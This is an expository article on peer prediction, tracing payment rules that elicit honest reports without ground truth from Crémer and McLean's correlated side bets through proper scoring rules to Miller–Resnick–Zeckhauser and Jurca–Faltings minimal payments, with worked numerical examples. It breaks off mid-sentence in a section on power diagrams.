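# From correlated side bets to peer prediction: eliciting the truth without ground truth

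## The problem of paying for reports that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for eliciting honest answers from people or AI models when nobody can check those answers against the truth. The designer, who sets the payments, asks several reporters about the same matter and pays each one according to how her report relates statistically to the others' reports. The idea comes from 1980s economics research on auctions in which bidders' private information is correlated. It got its name in the early 2000s from research on online reviews, and since 2024 researchers have used it to score written text and to evaluate and train language models.

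### Where the check is missing

Most schemes that pay for information check reports against ground truth, an independent and verifiable answer. An analyst's view of a stock can be checked against the later share price, and a weather forecast against the weather. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) dealt with situations that offer no such check. The "quality" of a product may have no objective measure. How often the product breaks down is objective, but only its current owners know it. An admissions committee's decision is visible, but a member with a veto can vote no to make sure the outcome agrees with her. Some outcomes arrive too late to motivate people reporting today.

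In peer grading, students mark one another's essays. If the teacher supplied a trusted mark for every essay, the students' marks would be unnecessary. Scientific journals face much the same problem with their referees. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, explains peer prediction using the example of reviewers who must say whether they liked a paper.

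Questions about a person's own conduct are harder still. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives the example of a survey that asks people about their involvement in crime. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) describes the general case, in which each person holds one private yes-or-no fact that no public event will ever reveal, and the buyer can compare each answer only with other people's answers.

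When an AI model gives an answer, the evaluator may be unable to judge it even after reading it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human supervisors as sometimes less capable than the systems they supervise, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, propose peer prediction for that situation. In mathematics, checking an answer can take years. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or even years to accept a major result. About 42% of the main results had a formal version that a computer can check, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication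 over a sign error. Each result without a formal version is still either correct or incorrect, but experts will probably determine which too late for anyone to base a payment on it.

Raters may need to be paid because forming an opinion takes effort that benefits only others, and because they like to be nice and may fear retaliation for a frank opinion. Some people do report for nothing. Miller and colleagues cite a large 1999 sample in which buyers and sellers on eBay left feedback on more than half of all transactions. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, describe two other obstacles to honest reporting: a crowd worker who earns a fee per task may click through without looking, and a diner may keep quiet about a good restaurant because she does not want it crowded. One could hire a second group to rate the raters, as the news site Slashdot did with its "meta-moderators",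 but Miller and colleagues object that somebody then has to motivate the second group.

### Signals, priors and best replies

The designer has only the reports to work with. Whether they are enough depends on what each reporter knows and what she expects of the others. A small example from Miller and colleagues makes both precise.

A product is either good or bad, with probability 0.5 each. Several raters try it, and each has one private experience of it, high (h) or low (l), which is called the rater's signal, or type in the auction literature. A rater gets h with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. Given the product's quality, the raters' signals are independent. Since the raters do not know the quality, however, their signals are correlated from their point of view. A rater who gets l has some reason to think that the product is bad, and hence that others will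 get l too.

These numbers make up the common prior, a joint probability distribution over everyone's signals that all reporters share before they observe their own. In the simplest mechanisms, the designer also knows this prior. Witkowski and Parkes think it is unreasonable in practice to assume that every user has the same prior, and they and others later built mechanisms that require weaker assumptions.

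The prior determines the probability of each pair of signals. Both raters see h with probability 0.5 × 0.85² + 0.5 × 0.45² = 0.4625. The first sees h and the second sees l with probability 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.1875, and the reverse is equally likely. Both see l with probability 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.5 × 0.55² = 0.1625.

| | Peer sees h | Peer sees l | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater sees h | 0.4625 | 0.1875 | 0.65 |
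| Rater sees l | 0.1875 | 0.1625 | 0.35 |

Bayes' rule gives each rater's belief about what the peer saw. For a rater who has seen h, only the upper row of the table matters, and the probability that the peer also saw h is 0.4625 / 0.65 = 0.712. (The 2004 working paper prints 0.51 in one place and uses 0.71 later; 0.71 is correct.) For a rater who has seen l, the probability that the peer saw h is 0.1875 / 0.35 = 0.536. Calculating from the product's quality gives the same results. Seeing h raises the probability that the product is good from 0.5 to 0.654, and seeing l lowers it to 0.214. The rater then averages the peer's chances of seeing h, 0.85 for a good product and 0.45 for a bad one, weighted by how likely the product is to be good or bad.

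A report is a best reply if it gives the reporter the highest expected payment, given her signal and how she expects the others to behave. This assumes that reporters care only about the payment and are indifferent to risk. In a truthful equilibrium, honesty is a best reply for each reporter if the others are honest. A flat fee meets this condition trivially because every report earns the same amount, so the slightest fear or laziness can change what someone reports. Designers therefore look for a strict equilibrium, in which any other report has a lower expected payment than the honest one.

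### Why payment for agreement fails

The obvious scheme pays a rater one unit whenever her report matches a peer's. If the peer is honest, a rater who saw h expects 0.712 units for reporting h and 0.288 for reporting l, so she tells the truth. But a rater who saw l expects 0.464 units for reporting l and 0.536 for reporting h. Because she does better by hiding her bad experience, honesty is not an equilibrium.

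Larger payments do not help, because they multiply both sides of the comparison by the same factor. Raters' ability to foresee one another's reasoning does not help either. If everyone expects everyone else to say h, each rater collects the full unit every time, compared with an average of 0.625 when all are honest (the two diagonal cells of the table). The designer then learns nothing about the product.

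Paying raters for agreement can sometimes elicit honest reports. Witkowski and Parkes use an example in which the better of two states has probability 0.7 and gives a high signal with probability 0.8, while the worse state gives one with probability only 0.1. A rater who saw a low signal then believes her peer has only a 0.34 chance of seeing a high one, so she expects to earn more by reporting honestly. With two possible signals, the scheme works if a rater who sees either one thinks her peer is more likely to see the same signal than the other. It fails when one signal is so common that a rater who sees the other still expects her peer to see the common one. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller with a stellar record, where a buyer who was treated badly still expects the next buyer to be satisfied. This is a serious defect because the rare complaint about a well-regarded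 seller is the report that other buyers would most like to have.

The scheme fails because it uses so little of what the rater believes. Her choice depends only on which answer she thinks the peer is more likely to give, and that answer is h whether she puts its probability at 0.712 or 0.536, even though these beliefs are far apart. A payment that depended on the whole belief, not only on the more likely answer, could distinguish between them.

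### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians had worked out such payments decades earlier for forecasts of events that later become public. A forecaster believes that outcome i, one of m possible outcomes, has probability qᵢ, but she may report different probabilities pᵢ. A scoring rule pays her S(p, i) if outcome i occurs. The rule is proper if reporting p = q maximizes her expected payment under her true belief q, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

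*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and credits McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition in 1956. It treats scores as penalties, as most recent literature does. The formulas here treat them as rewards, which only changes the sign.

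The quadratic rule, Brier's, pays

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ²

up to a constant, which makes no difference to incentives. The first term rewards probability placed on what actually happens. The second charges for probability placed anywhere, and charges more steeply the more of it sits in one place. A forecaster with belief q who states p expects 2Σⱼ qⱼpⱼ − Σⱼ pⱼ². Had she stated q, she would have expected Σⱼ qⱼ². The difference is

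Σⱼ qⱼ² − 2Σⱼ qⱼpⱼ + Σⱼ pⱼ² = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²,

the squared distance between what she said and what she believed. It is zero if the two coincide and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

The logarithmic rule, which goes back to Good in 1952, pays S(p, i) = ln pᵢ and looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. By the same subtraction a false forecast costs her

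Σⱼ qⱼ ln qⱼ − Σⱼ qⱼ ln pⱼ = Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / pⱼ).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard information-theory measure of how far one distribution is from another. It too is zero only when p = q.

The quadratic and logarithmic rules penalize the same errors differently. Suppose a forecaster believes it will rain with probability 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, her expected loss from misreporting is 0.08 whether she says 0.9 or 0.5, since both are equally far from her belief. Under the logarithmic rule, it is 0.154 if she says 0.9 and only 0.082 if she says 0.5. If she claims to be certain of rain, the quadratic loss is 0.18, but the logarithmic loss is infinite because she has given probability zero to no rain, which she believes has probability 0.3.

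Some plausible rules lack this property. The linear rule S(p, i) = pᵢ pays the forecaster the probability she gave to the actual outcome. With a belief of 0.7, she expects 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 if she is honest and 0.70 if she claims certainty, so she has an incentive to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery also discuss the zero-one score, which pays one unit if the outcome the forecaster called most probable occurs. It is proper but not strictly proper, because she earns the same whether she says 0.51 or 0.99. Paying a rater for agreeing with a peer amounts to a zero-one score on the peer's report, so it elicits her guess about the majority but not the probability she assigns to that guess.

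### Stochastic relevance

A strictly proper rule can elicit a rater's belief about her peer. The designer, however, wants to know what she saw, and her belief reveals that only if different signals lead to different beliefs. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance. One rater's signal is stochastically relevant for another's if, for any two distinct signals s and s′ that the first rater might see, Pr(t | s) ≠ Pr(t | s′) for at least one signal t of the second. The running example meets the condition because 0.712 differs from 0.536, even though h is more likely in both cases. Miller and colleagues built the original peer-prediction mechanism on this difference.

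The condition fails if all raters already know that the product is good, because the peer then sees h with probability 0.85 whatever the rater herself saw. It also fails for any part of an experience that is unrelated to other raters' experiences, such as a dent that one courier made in the box. A payment that depends only on peers' reports cannot give a rater a strict incentive to report the dent truthfully.

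Miller and colleagues prove that in their model the condition holds for all but coincidental choices of the probabilities, and they set the exceptions aside. This guarantees that the beliefs differ, but the difference may be tiny. With two signals, the gap between the two beliefs equals the variance of the chance of h across product types, divided by Pr(h) × Pr(l). In the running example, the gap is 0.04 / 0.2275 = 0.176. If good products instead pleased 66% of raters and bad ones 64%, the condition would still hold, but the gap would be 400 times smaller. The quadratic loss from stating one belief in place of the other would be 160,000 times smaller, because it is proportional to the square of the gap. The designer can scale up the payments to compensate, but almost any outside motive to lie will outweigh the incentive from payments of ordinary size.

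## Crémer and McLean's side bets on correlated types

Almost twenty years before peer prediction got its name, economists studying auctions worked out payments that use an agent's whole belief about another agent. Their problem was that a buyer knows what a good is worth to her and the seller does not, so she can understate its worth and keep a surplus, the difference between what it is worth to her and what she pays. Crémer and McLean (1985), in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, gave conditions under which a seller can take all of this surplus. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when this is possible in an auction of a single object. Both results need buyers who know something about each other that the seller does not. If values are correlated, a buyer's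 value shapes what she expects the others to report, just as a rater's signal does, and the seller can make her bet on those reports.

### A bet that breaks even only for the honest

Suppose a seller has one unit for each of two buyers, whose types follow the probabilities in the previous section's table. Type h buyers value the good at 10 and type l buyers value it at 6. If the seller posts a price of 10, only type h buyers buy, and his expected revenue is 6.5 per buyer. If he posts 6, everyone buys and he gets 6 per buyer. A seller who could see the types would charge each buyer her full value and expect 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 6 = 8.6 per buyer.

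The seller could ask each buyer for her type and charge her the value she reports. A buyer of type l who claims to be type h would pay 10 for something worth 6 to her, so she has no reason to lie. But a buyer of type h who claims to be type l would pay 6 for something worth 10 to her, gaining 4. To remove that gain, the seller attaches to each report a side bet that pays or charges the buyer depending on what the other buyer reports.

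| | Peer reports h | Peer reports l | Worth to type h | Worth to type l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet attached to report h | +1 | −2.467 | 0 | −0.610 |
| Bet attached to report l | −1 | +1.154 | −0.379 | 0 |

The seller sets the odds using the beliefs of the type the bet is meant for. Type l thinks that her peer is h with probability 0.536 and l with probability 0.464. A bet that costs her 1 when her peer is h must therefore pay her 0.536 / 0.464 = 1.154 when her peer is l for her to break even. Type h thinks her peer is h with probability 0.712, so the same bet is worth −0.712 + 0.288 × 1.154 = −0.379 to her. With two possible peer reports, type h's expected loss equals the difference between the bet's two outcomes (2.154) times the difference between the two types' beliefs (0.176).

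The seller multiplies the bet attached to l until it costs a lying type h more than the 4 she gains. At a stake of 4 / 0.379, or about 10.6, she is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and at any higher stake she strictly prefers the truth. The bet attached to h can have a stake of zero, because nobody is tempted to claim h falsely. If each buyer expects the other to be honest, honesty is a best reply for both, each expects a surplus of zero, and the seller expects his 8.6.

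The bet exposes the honest type l to risk. With probability 0.536 her peer reports h, and she pays 6 for the good and loses 10.6 on the bet, a total of 16.6 for something she values at 6. With probability 0.464 she wins about 12.2, which leaves her with the good and 6.2 in cash. She breaks even on average, but more than half the time a truthful report leaves her with a large loss.

Myerson had already built such a bet in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), for an auction of one object. Each of two bidders values the object at 10 or at 100, and each thinks that the other has the same value as she does with probability 2/3. The bidder who reports the higher value gets the object and pays that value, with ties broken by a coin toss. A bidder who reports 10 must also accept a "side-bet", as Myerson called it, in which she pays 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports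 10. The bet's expected value is −30 × 1/3 + 15 × 2/3 = 0 for an honest low bidder, but −30 × 2/3 + 15 × 1/3 = −15 for a high bidder who claims to be low. Her lie helps her only if the other bidder is also low, which has probability 1/3, and she wins the coin toss. She then gets the object for 90 less than its value, so her expected gain from lying is 90 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 15, which the bet cancels exactly.

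The seller in Myerson's example expects 70, the whole value of the object to the bidders. If he isn't allowed to pay the bidders, he can expect at most 66⅔. Myerson also noticed that the auction has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always claim to be low and the seller gives away the object and 20 in cash every time. Myerson pointed out that other designs make the honest equilibrium unique, but the bet by itself only makes honesty a best reply when the other bidder is honest.

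### When such bets exist

The construction works for any finite number of types. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, set out the standard proof, given here with bets written as winnings where they write costs. Let πₜ be the belief of type t, a list of probabilities for what the others report, and let vₜ be her value for the good. The seller needs a bet bₜ, a list of winnings for each thing the others might report, such that

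πₜ · bₜ = 0, and πₛ · bₜ < 0 for every other type s,

where the dot stands for the expected value of the bet under that belief. If type s claims to be t and the stake is αₜ, she expects

vₛ − vₜ + αₜ (πₛ · bₜ).

The last term is negative, so the seller can make the whole expression negative by choosing αₜ larger than (vₛ − vₜ) / |πₛ · bₜ| for every s. With finitely many types, a large enough finite stake always exists. In the example, the formula again gives 4 / 0.379.

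The required bets, each worth zero to its own type t and less than zero to every other type, exist for every type if and only if no type's belief is a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. This condition is called convex independence. If πₜ is a weighted average of the others' beliefs, then a bet's value to type t is the same weighted average of its values to the others, which cannot be zero when those values are all negative. If πₜ instead lies outside the set of all such averages, a flat surface can pass through πₜ with every other belief on one side of it, and the coefficients of that surface give the winnings.

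With two types, the condition requires only that their beliefs differ, because an average of a single belief is that belief itself. With three or more types, the condition is stronger than the stochastic relevance of the previous section.

### Getting the truth without taking the surplus

Suppose three types believe that the peer will report h rather than l with probability 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Their beliefs differ, but the middle one is the average of the outer two. Any bet that breaks even for the middle type pays some amount if the peer reports h and the opposite amount if the peer reports l. If the 0.8 type has an expected loss from the bet, the 0.2 type has an equal expected profit, and vice versa.

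Whether this hurts the seller depends on the values. Let the 0.8 type value the good at 10, the middle type at 6 and the 0.2 type at 4, and let each pay her reported value. The 0.8 type gains 4 by claiming to be the middle type. To deter her, the seller attaches a bet to the middle report. A buyer who makes that report loses 6.67 if the peer reports h and wins 6.67 if the peer reports l. This bet is worth −4 to the 0.8 type but +4 to the 0.2 type, who can then gain 2 by claiming to be the middle type, even after overpaying by 2 for the good. A smaller bet leaves more surplus to the 0.8 type and less to the 0.2 type. Whatever the bet, the surpluses of these two types add up to at least 2 as long as the seller sells to all three types.

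He would not have had this problem if the middle type had valued the good at 7 or more, the average of 10 and 4. So convex independence is the condition for taking the whole surplus whatever the values are. When it fails, full extraction is still possible for some values.

If the seller only wants the buyers to tell the truth, it is enough that each type has a different belief about the peer's report. On top of the trade, he can pay each buyer a quadratic score for the forecast of the peer's report that her own report implies. As the previous section showed, stating a wrong belief lowers her expected score by the squared distance between that belief and her true one. In the example, this is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 between neighbouring types and 0.72 between the outer types. The only tempting lies are reporting 6 instead of 10, 4 instead of 10, and 4 instead of 6, which gain 4, 6 and 2. To cancel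 these gains, the seller must multiply the score by 4 / 0.18 = 22.2, 6 / 0.72 = 8.3 and 2 / 0.18 = 11.1 respectively. A factor slightly above 22.2 therefore makes every lie unprofitable, even for the type whose belief is between the other two.

With these payments, the seller cannot get all the money back. An honest forecaster's expected quadratic score is the sum of her squared probabilities, which is 0.68 for the outer types and 0.50 for the middle type. Multiplying by 22.2 gives expected payments of 15.1 and 11.1. The seller can subtract 11.1 from every payment without affecting anyone's choice among reports, which leaves the middle type with no surplus and each outer type with 4. If he subtracts more from everyone, the middle type refuses to take part. If he subtracts more only when someone reports a belief of 0.8, the 0.8 type goes back to lying.

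Miller, Pratt and colleagues (2007), in *Mechanism design with multidimensional, continuous types and interdependent valuations*, turned this argument into a general method. They assume that an agent's payoff from the designer's decision lies between −M and M, so a lie can gain her at most 2M. If there are finitely many types with distinct beliefs, the squared distance between two types' beliefs has a smallest value δ, and any scale factor above 2M / δ makes honesty an agent's best reply when the others are honest. The argument depends on the designer's decision only through the bound M.

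Miller and colleagues also allow types to vary continuously. In that case no δ exists, because an agent can always tell a lie so small that it barely lowers her expected score. They therefore prove that scaled scores make truth-telling nearly a best reply. Under a slightly stronger condition on beliefs, there is an exact equilibrium in which reports are as close to the truth as the designer likes. With at least three agents, the payments can also sum to zero. Each agent's score depends only on her report and that of the peer she predicts, so the designer can charge it to a third agent, whose report does not affect it.

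Neither method can separate two types who hold the same belief. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show how this prevents full extraction. If one buyer values the good at 10, another values it at 6, and both have the same beliefs about their peers, every bet is worth the same to both. The first buyer can always copy the second's report and keep the difference of 4.

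How likely such a pair is depends on what one assumes. If the number of types is fixed and there are at least as many possible peer reports as types, convex independence holds for almost all beliefs. Heifetz and Neeman object that nothing fixes the number of types in advance. Suppose a seller thinks there is a 90% chance that buyers come from a population where beliefs reveal values, and a 10% chance that they come from one where beliefs and values are unrelated. His model then contains types from both populations, including some who share a belief but differ in value, so full extraction fails. Later authors disagreed about how rare the favourable cases are, because the answer depends on the mathematical definition of "rare". Similarly, the claim that stochastic relevance holds outside coincidental cases is true in a model where raters differ only in their signal about the product, but it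 may fail if they also differ in taste or temperament.

### Honesty whatever the others report

So far, honesty has been a best reply only if the others are honest. The 1988 paper also characterizes auctions with dominant strategies, in which honesty is best whatever the others report. Extraction then requires the full-rank condition. Each type's belief is one row of a matrix, with a column for each combination of the others' types, and the rows must be linearly independent. This means no row can be a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights.

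This condition is stronger than convex independence. Four beliefs at the corners of a square are convexly independent, because no corner is a weighted average of the other three, but they fail the stronger condition because each corner equals the sum of its two neighbours minus the opposite corner.

The construction starts from a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so that honest bidding is already a dominant strategy. Let the two buyers of the running example compete for a single unit. An honest type h makes a profit only if her peer is l, when she pays 6 for something worth 10. That is worth 0.288 × 4 = 1.154 to her on average. Type l never makes a profit. The seller now adds an entry fee that depends only on the peer's report: c(h) if the peer reports h and c(l) if the peer reports l. He wants each type to expect to pay exactly what she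 expects to gain:

0.712 c(h) + 0.288 c(l) = 1.154 for type h,

0.536 c(h) + 0.464 c(l) = 0 for type l.

The solution is c(h) = 3.05 and c(l) = −3.52, so a buyer pays 3.05 if her rival reports h and receives 3.52 if her rival reports l. Both types now expect zero surplus, and honest bidding remains dominant because a buyer's own bid doesn't affect her fee. Full rank guarantees that such equations have a solution for any profits on the right-hand side. The three beliefs 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 cannot satisfy the full-rank condition, because three rows with two columns are always linearly dependent. In the 1985 paper, a buyer's value may depend on what the others know, and honesty is a best reply whatever the others' types are, as long as they report honestly.

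### Why peer prediction can use the weaker condition

A seller wants buyers' information so that he can charge them as much as possible, and any surplus he leaves them is lost revenue. A designer who collects reviews or grades wants the information itself and expects to pay for it. If some reporters earn more than others because their signals give them sharper beliefs, he pays somewhat more. He can also add a constant to every payment so that nobody ever owes him money, which a seller who wants the whole surplus cannot do. Peer prediction therefore only requires beliefs to differ, even if one of them is an average of others.

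How much the designer pays still depends on how much the beliefs differ. In the running table, the quadratic loss from reporting the wrong signal is 2 × 0.176² = 0.062. Suppose that a rater would gain the equivalent of 0.5 units by hiding a bad experience, perhaps because the seller is a friend. To offset that gain, the designer has to multiply the score by about 8.1. If he also adds a constant that keeps every payment at zero or above, he pays about 4.6 units per honest report, roughly nine times the rater's gain from hiding the experience.

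Most criticism of Crémer and McLean's result concerns its assumptions. The result puts no upper limit on the stakes, which grow as the correlation weakens. If good products pleased 66% of buyers and bad ones 64%, the stake in the running example would rise from 10.6 to almost 3,200, for a good worth 6 or 10. Peck and Rampal (2021), in *Optimal Monopoly Mechanisms with Demand Uncertainty*, object that a consumer who has to pay far more than the good is worth to her will often walk away. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, cap the agent's loss and find how low the cap can be before the designer can no longer get the ideal outcome. The result also requires buyers to be indifferent to risk. According to Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, Robert showed that full extraction fails if buyers are risk-averse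 or have limited liability. The seller must also know what each type believes about her peer. An honest type l who thinks her peer is h with probability 0.6, where the seller assumed 0.536, expects to lose about 1.5 on her bet and stays away. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, let the seller know only a range for each type's belief. Full extraction survives if the ranges are narrow and fails if they are wide, and in some cases the seller can then do no better than offer everyone a single contract. A designer who pays for reports can avoid the problem of limited liability by spending more, and a rater's temptation to lie is usually smaller than a buyer's, but risk aversion and mistaken beliefs remain problems for him.

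### From group decisions to scoring rules

The idea of paying people according to their beliefs about others is older than the auction results, and it was first used to balance payments within a group rather than to make a profit. Vickrey, Clarke and Groves had found payments that make honesty a dominant strategy when a group makes a joint decision and each member's preferences depend only on what she herself knows. These payments generally do not sum to zero, so someone outside the group has to cover a deficit or take away a surplus. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979 and 1982) required only that honesty be each member's best reply when the others are honest. Miller, Pratt and colleagues recount that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that payments that sum to zero can then support any efficient decision, if the members' beliefs about one another meet a condition called compatibility. Later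 work found that with three or more members, nearly all distributions of types meet this condition.

Crémer and McLean proved that suitable bets exist, but each bet has to fit a particular set of types. In *Efficiency Despite Mutually Payoff-Relevant Private Information*, Johnson, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1990) used proper scoring rules, a ready-made tool from statistics, to build budget-balancing transfers for agents with finitely many types, whose preferences may depend on one another's private information. These transfers work if the designer's information depends, "however slightly", on everything relevant that the agents know. That information may consist only of the agents' messages. The same scoring formula works for every set of distinct beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to search for a separating surface.

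Kandori and Matsushima used a scoring rule for a different purpose. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998) studies players who interact repeatedly and each see different evidence about what the others did. Its main example is a cartel whose members may secretly cut prices. A firm cannot see its rivals' prices, but its own sales give it some evidence of them. Kandori and Matsushima construct equilibria in which the firms voluntarily tell each other what they observed, and these reports help sustain cooperation. In 2004, Miller and colleagues extended the scoring-rule method from cartels and group decisions to product reviews. They noted that one of Kandori and Matsushima's assumptions about the firms' signals is identical to stochastic relevance.

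## The original peer-prediction mechanism

In the mechanism that Miller and colleagues published in 2005, a rater reports only her signal. The designer picks another rater of the same product, the reference rater, and uses the common prior to compute the probabilities that someone with the reported signal would assign to the reference rater's signal. He treats these probabilities as the rater's forecast and pays her using a proper scoring rule that compares the forecast with the reference rater's report. In the running example, reporting h counts as forecasting h with probability 0.712, and reporting l counts as forecasting h with probability 0.536. The rater doesn't have to calculate anything herself, as long as she trusts the designer to get the forecast right.

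The table gives the payments under the logarithmic rule. The last two columns show what a rater expects if the reference rater is honest.

| | Reference rater reports h | Reference rater reports l | Expected after seeing h | Expected after seeing l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report h | −0.340 | −1.243 | −0.601 | −0.760 |
| Report l | −0.624 | −0.767 | −0.665 | −0.691 |

A rater who saw l still thinks that the reference rater will more likely report h, and two matching reports of h carry the smallest penalty in the table. But a false h also exposes her to the largest penalty, with probability 0.464. She expects −0.69 from honesty and −0.76 from reporting h, so she tells the truth. (The 2004 working paper gives −0.75 because it calculates with rounded probabilities.)

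### Why honesty is an equilibrium

Suppose a rater has seen s and reports a. If the reference rater reports t, she receives S(Pr(· | a), t), where S is a strictly proper scoring rule and Pr(· | a) lists the probabilities of the reference rater's possible signals given a. The rater's own belief about the reference rater's signal is Pr(· | s). If the reference rater is honest, her report equals her signal, so Pr(· | s) is also the rater's belief about the report. Her expected payment is then

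Σₜ Pr(t | s) S(Pr(· | a), t).

Because S is strictly proper, this sum is largest only when the forecast Pr(· | a) equals the belief Pr(· | s). By stochastic relevance, different signals lead to different beliefs, so only the honest report a = s maximizes the sum. The same argument applies to every rater, so honesty is a strict equilibrium.

The argument uses the reference rater's honesty in one step, to turn a belief about her signal into a belief about her report. A rater who expected her to report h whatever her signal would do best to report h too, for a penalty of 0.340 instead of 0.624, which is how equilibria other than honest reporting arise.

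Crémer and McLean's side bets share much of this structure. The payment to one person depends on what another reports, the designer has to know which belief goes with which signal, and honesty is a best reply if the others are honest. Miller and colleagues left out the trade, so there is no good to sell or surplus to extract, and the designer pays the reporter. If the reporter has no outside reason to lie, any positive multiple of the score, however small, is enough to keep honesty a best reply.

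### Paying for effort

Reporting honestly instead of lying raises a rater's expected score by only 0.069 if she saw l and 0.065 if she saw h. These margins are too small to motivate much work. A rater who never tries the product does best to report h, the more common signal, and her expected score is −0.656. If she tries it and reports honestly, her expected score is −0.632. Trying the product therefore gains her 0.024, which is the margin of 0.069 times the 0.35 probability that she sees l and changes her report.

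Multiplying every payment by the same positive factor multiplies this gain by that factor and doesn't change the ranking of reports. If trying the product costs one unit, any factor above 41.5 makes it worthwhile. In general, the factor must exceed the cost divided by the gain. Miller and colleagues prove that the gain is positive whenever stochastic relevance holds.

At a factor of 41.5, however, the penalties run from 14 to 52 units, and no rater would volunteer. The designer can fix this by adding a constant to every payment, which doesn't change the incentives for honesty or effort. A constant of about 51.5 raises the worst payment to zero. The designer then pays an average of about 25 units for a report that costs the rater one unit to produce.

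Miller and colleagues use the same factor to outweigh conflicts of interest, such as a bribe from a vendor or a friendship with the restaurant's owner. If raters can choose how hard to work, a factor high enough to outweigh a bribe may also induce more effort than the designer wants.

### The smallest sufficient payments

Most of those 25 units are avoidable. *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback* (Jurca and Faltings, 2006) replaces the scoring formula with a computer search for the lowest payments. The designer chooses a payment for each pair of reports to minimize the average payment to an honest rater, subject to three kinds of constraint. Honesty must earn the rater more than each lie, by at least what that lie would earn elsewhere, an honest report must cover the cost of making it, and no payment may be negative. The objective and constraints are linear in the payments,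 so this is a linear programme. An ordinary laptop of the time solved it in about half a second for 16 possible signals.

Jurca and Faltings give the example of a plumber who is good with probability 0.8. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers and bad ones 20%. The job's price is set at 1, and writing a report costs the customer 0.01. A satisfied customer would gain 0.06 by reporting bad work, because a good plumber with a poor reputation stays cheap and available. A dissatisfied customer would gain 0.02 by reporting good work. The cheapest payments are 0.086 if two customers both report good work, 0.1 if both report bad work, and nothing if they disagree. (The paper prints the 0.1 as a payment for disagreement, but its constraints require agreement.) The designer pays 0.07 on average. Standard scoring rules, with a constant added to keep payments from going negative, would cost between 0.17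 and 0.22. Jurca and Faltings found a similar ratio between the two costs in 2,000 randomly generated settings.

For two signals, Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, also derived the solution as a formula. If honesty must beat lying by a margin Λ, and the designer uses one reference rater, he pays

Λ × [Pr(l | h) + Pr(l | l)] / [Pr(h | h) − Pr(h | l)] if both report h,

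Λ × [Pr(h | h) + Pr(h | l)] / [Pr(h | h) − Pr(h | l)] if both report l,

and nothing otherwise. In the running example, a rater who would gain 0.5 by hiding a bad experience stays honest for payments of 2.14 and 3.55. The average is 1.57 units per report, compared with 4.6 for the quadratic score with a single added constant.

The single constant causes the difference. A rater cannot influence what the reference rater reports, so the designer can subtract one amount from her payment when that report is h and another when it is l without changing her choice. If he subtracts as much as he can in each case, the quadratic payments become exactly 2.14 and 3.55. This matters more when signals are only weakly related to quality. If good products pleased 66% of raters and bad ones 64%, a margin of 1 would cost about a million units per report with a single constant and about 1,040 with the cheapest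 payments. A drawback of the cheapest payments is that raters who all agreed to report l would collect 3.55 every time.

In 2006, Jurca and Faltings found two more ways to reduce payments. The first is to compare each report with several others. In the plumber example, this lowers the average payment from 0.07 to 0.055 with two reference reports and to 0.052 with three, but with eight possible signals, extra reports save only about 4%. The second is to withhold some reports from publication, more often when the other reports contradict them and a lie of that kind would be profitable. A liar then gains less, so the designer can pay less, although he still pays for the reports he withholds. If he accepts losing up to 2% of the useful reports, the average payment for the plumber falls to 0.02.

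### Which payment rules work

With two signals, a rater's belief is a single number q, the probability that the reference rater reports h, and a payment rule sets a cut-off for q. Under the payments of 2.14 and 3.55, a rater expects 2.14q from reporting h and 3.55(1 − q) from reporting l. These are equal at q = 0.624, so she reports h if her belief is above 0.624 and l if it is below. The two beliefs in the example, 0.536 and 0.712, lie on opposite sides of this cut-off. Equal payments for any agreement put the cut-off at 0.5, below both beliefs, so every rater reports h. Honesty is a strict best reply for any cut-off between the two beliefs, provided that reporting h pays better above it.

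Frongillo and Witkowski (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, extended this picture to any number of signals. With three signals, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one signal. A payment rule divides the triangle into regions, one for each report, where that report pays best. They proved that these regions form a power diagram, and that every power diagram comes from some payment rule.

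A power diagram gives each report a point v and a weight w. The report's region contains the beliefs p for which ‖p − v‖² − w, a squared distance less the weight, is smaller than for any other report. To get from payments to the diagram, let v be the list of payments for a report and w the squared length of that list. Then

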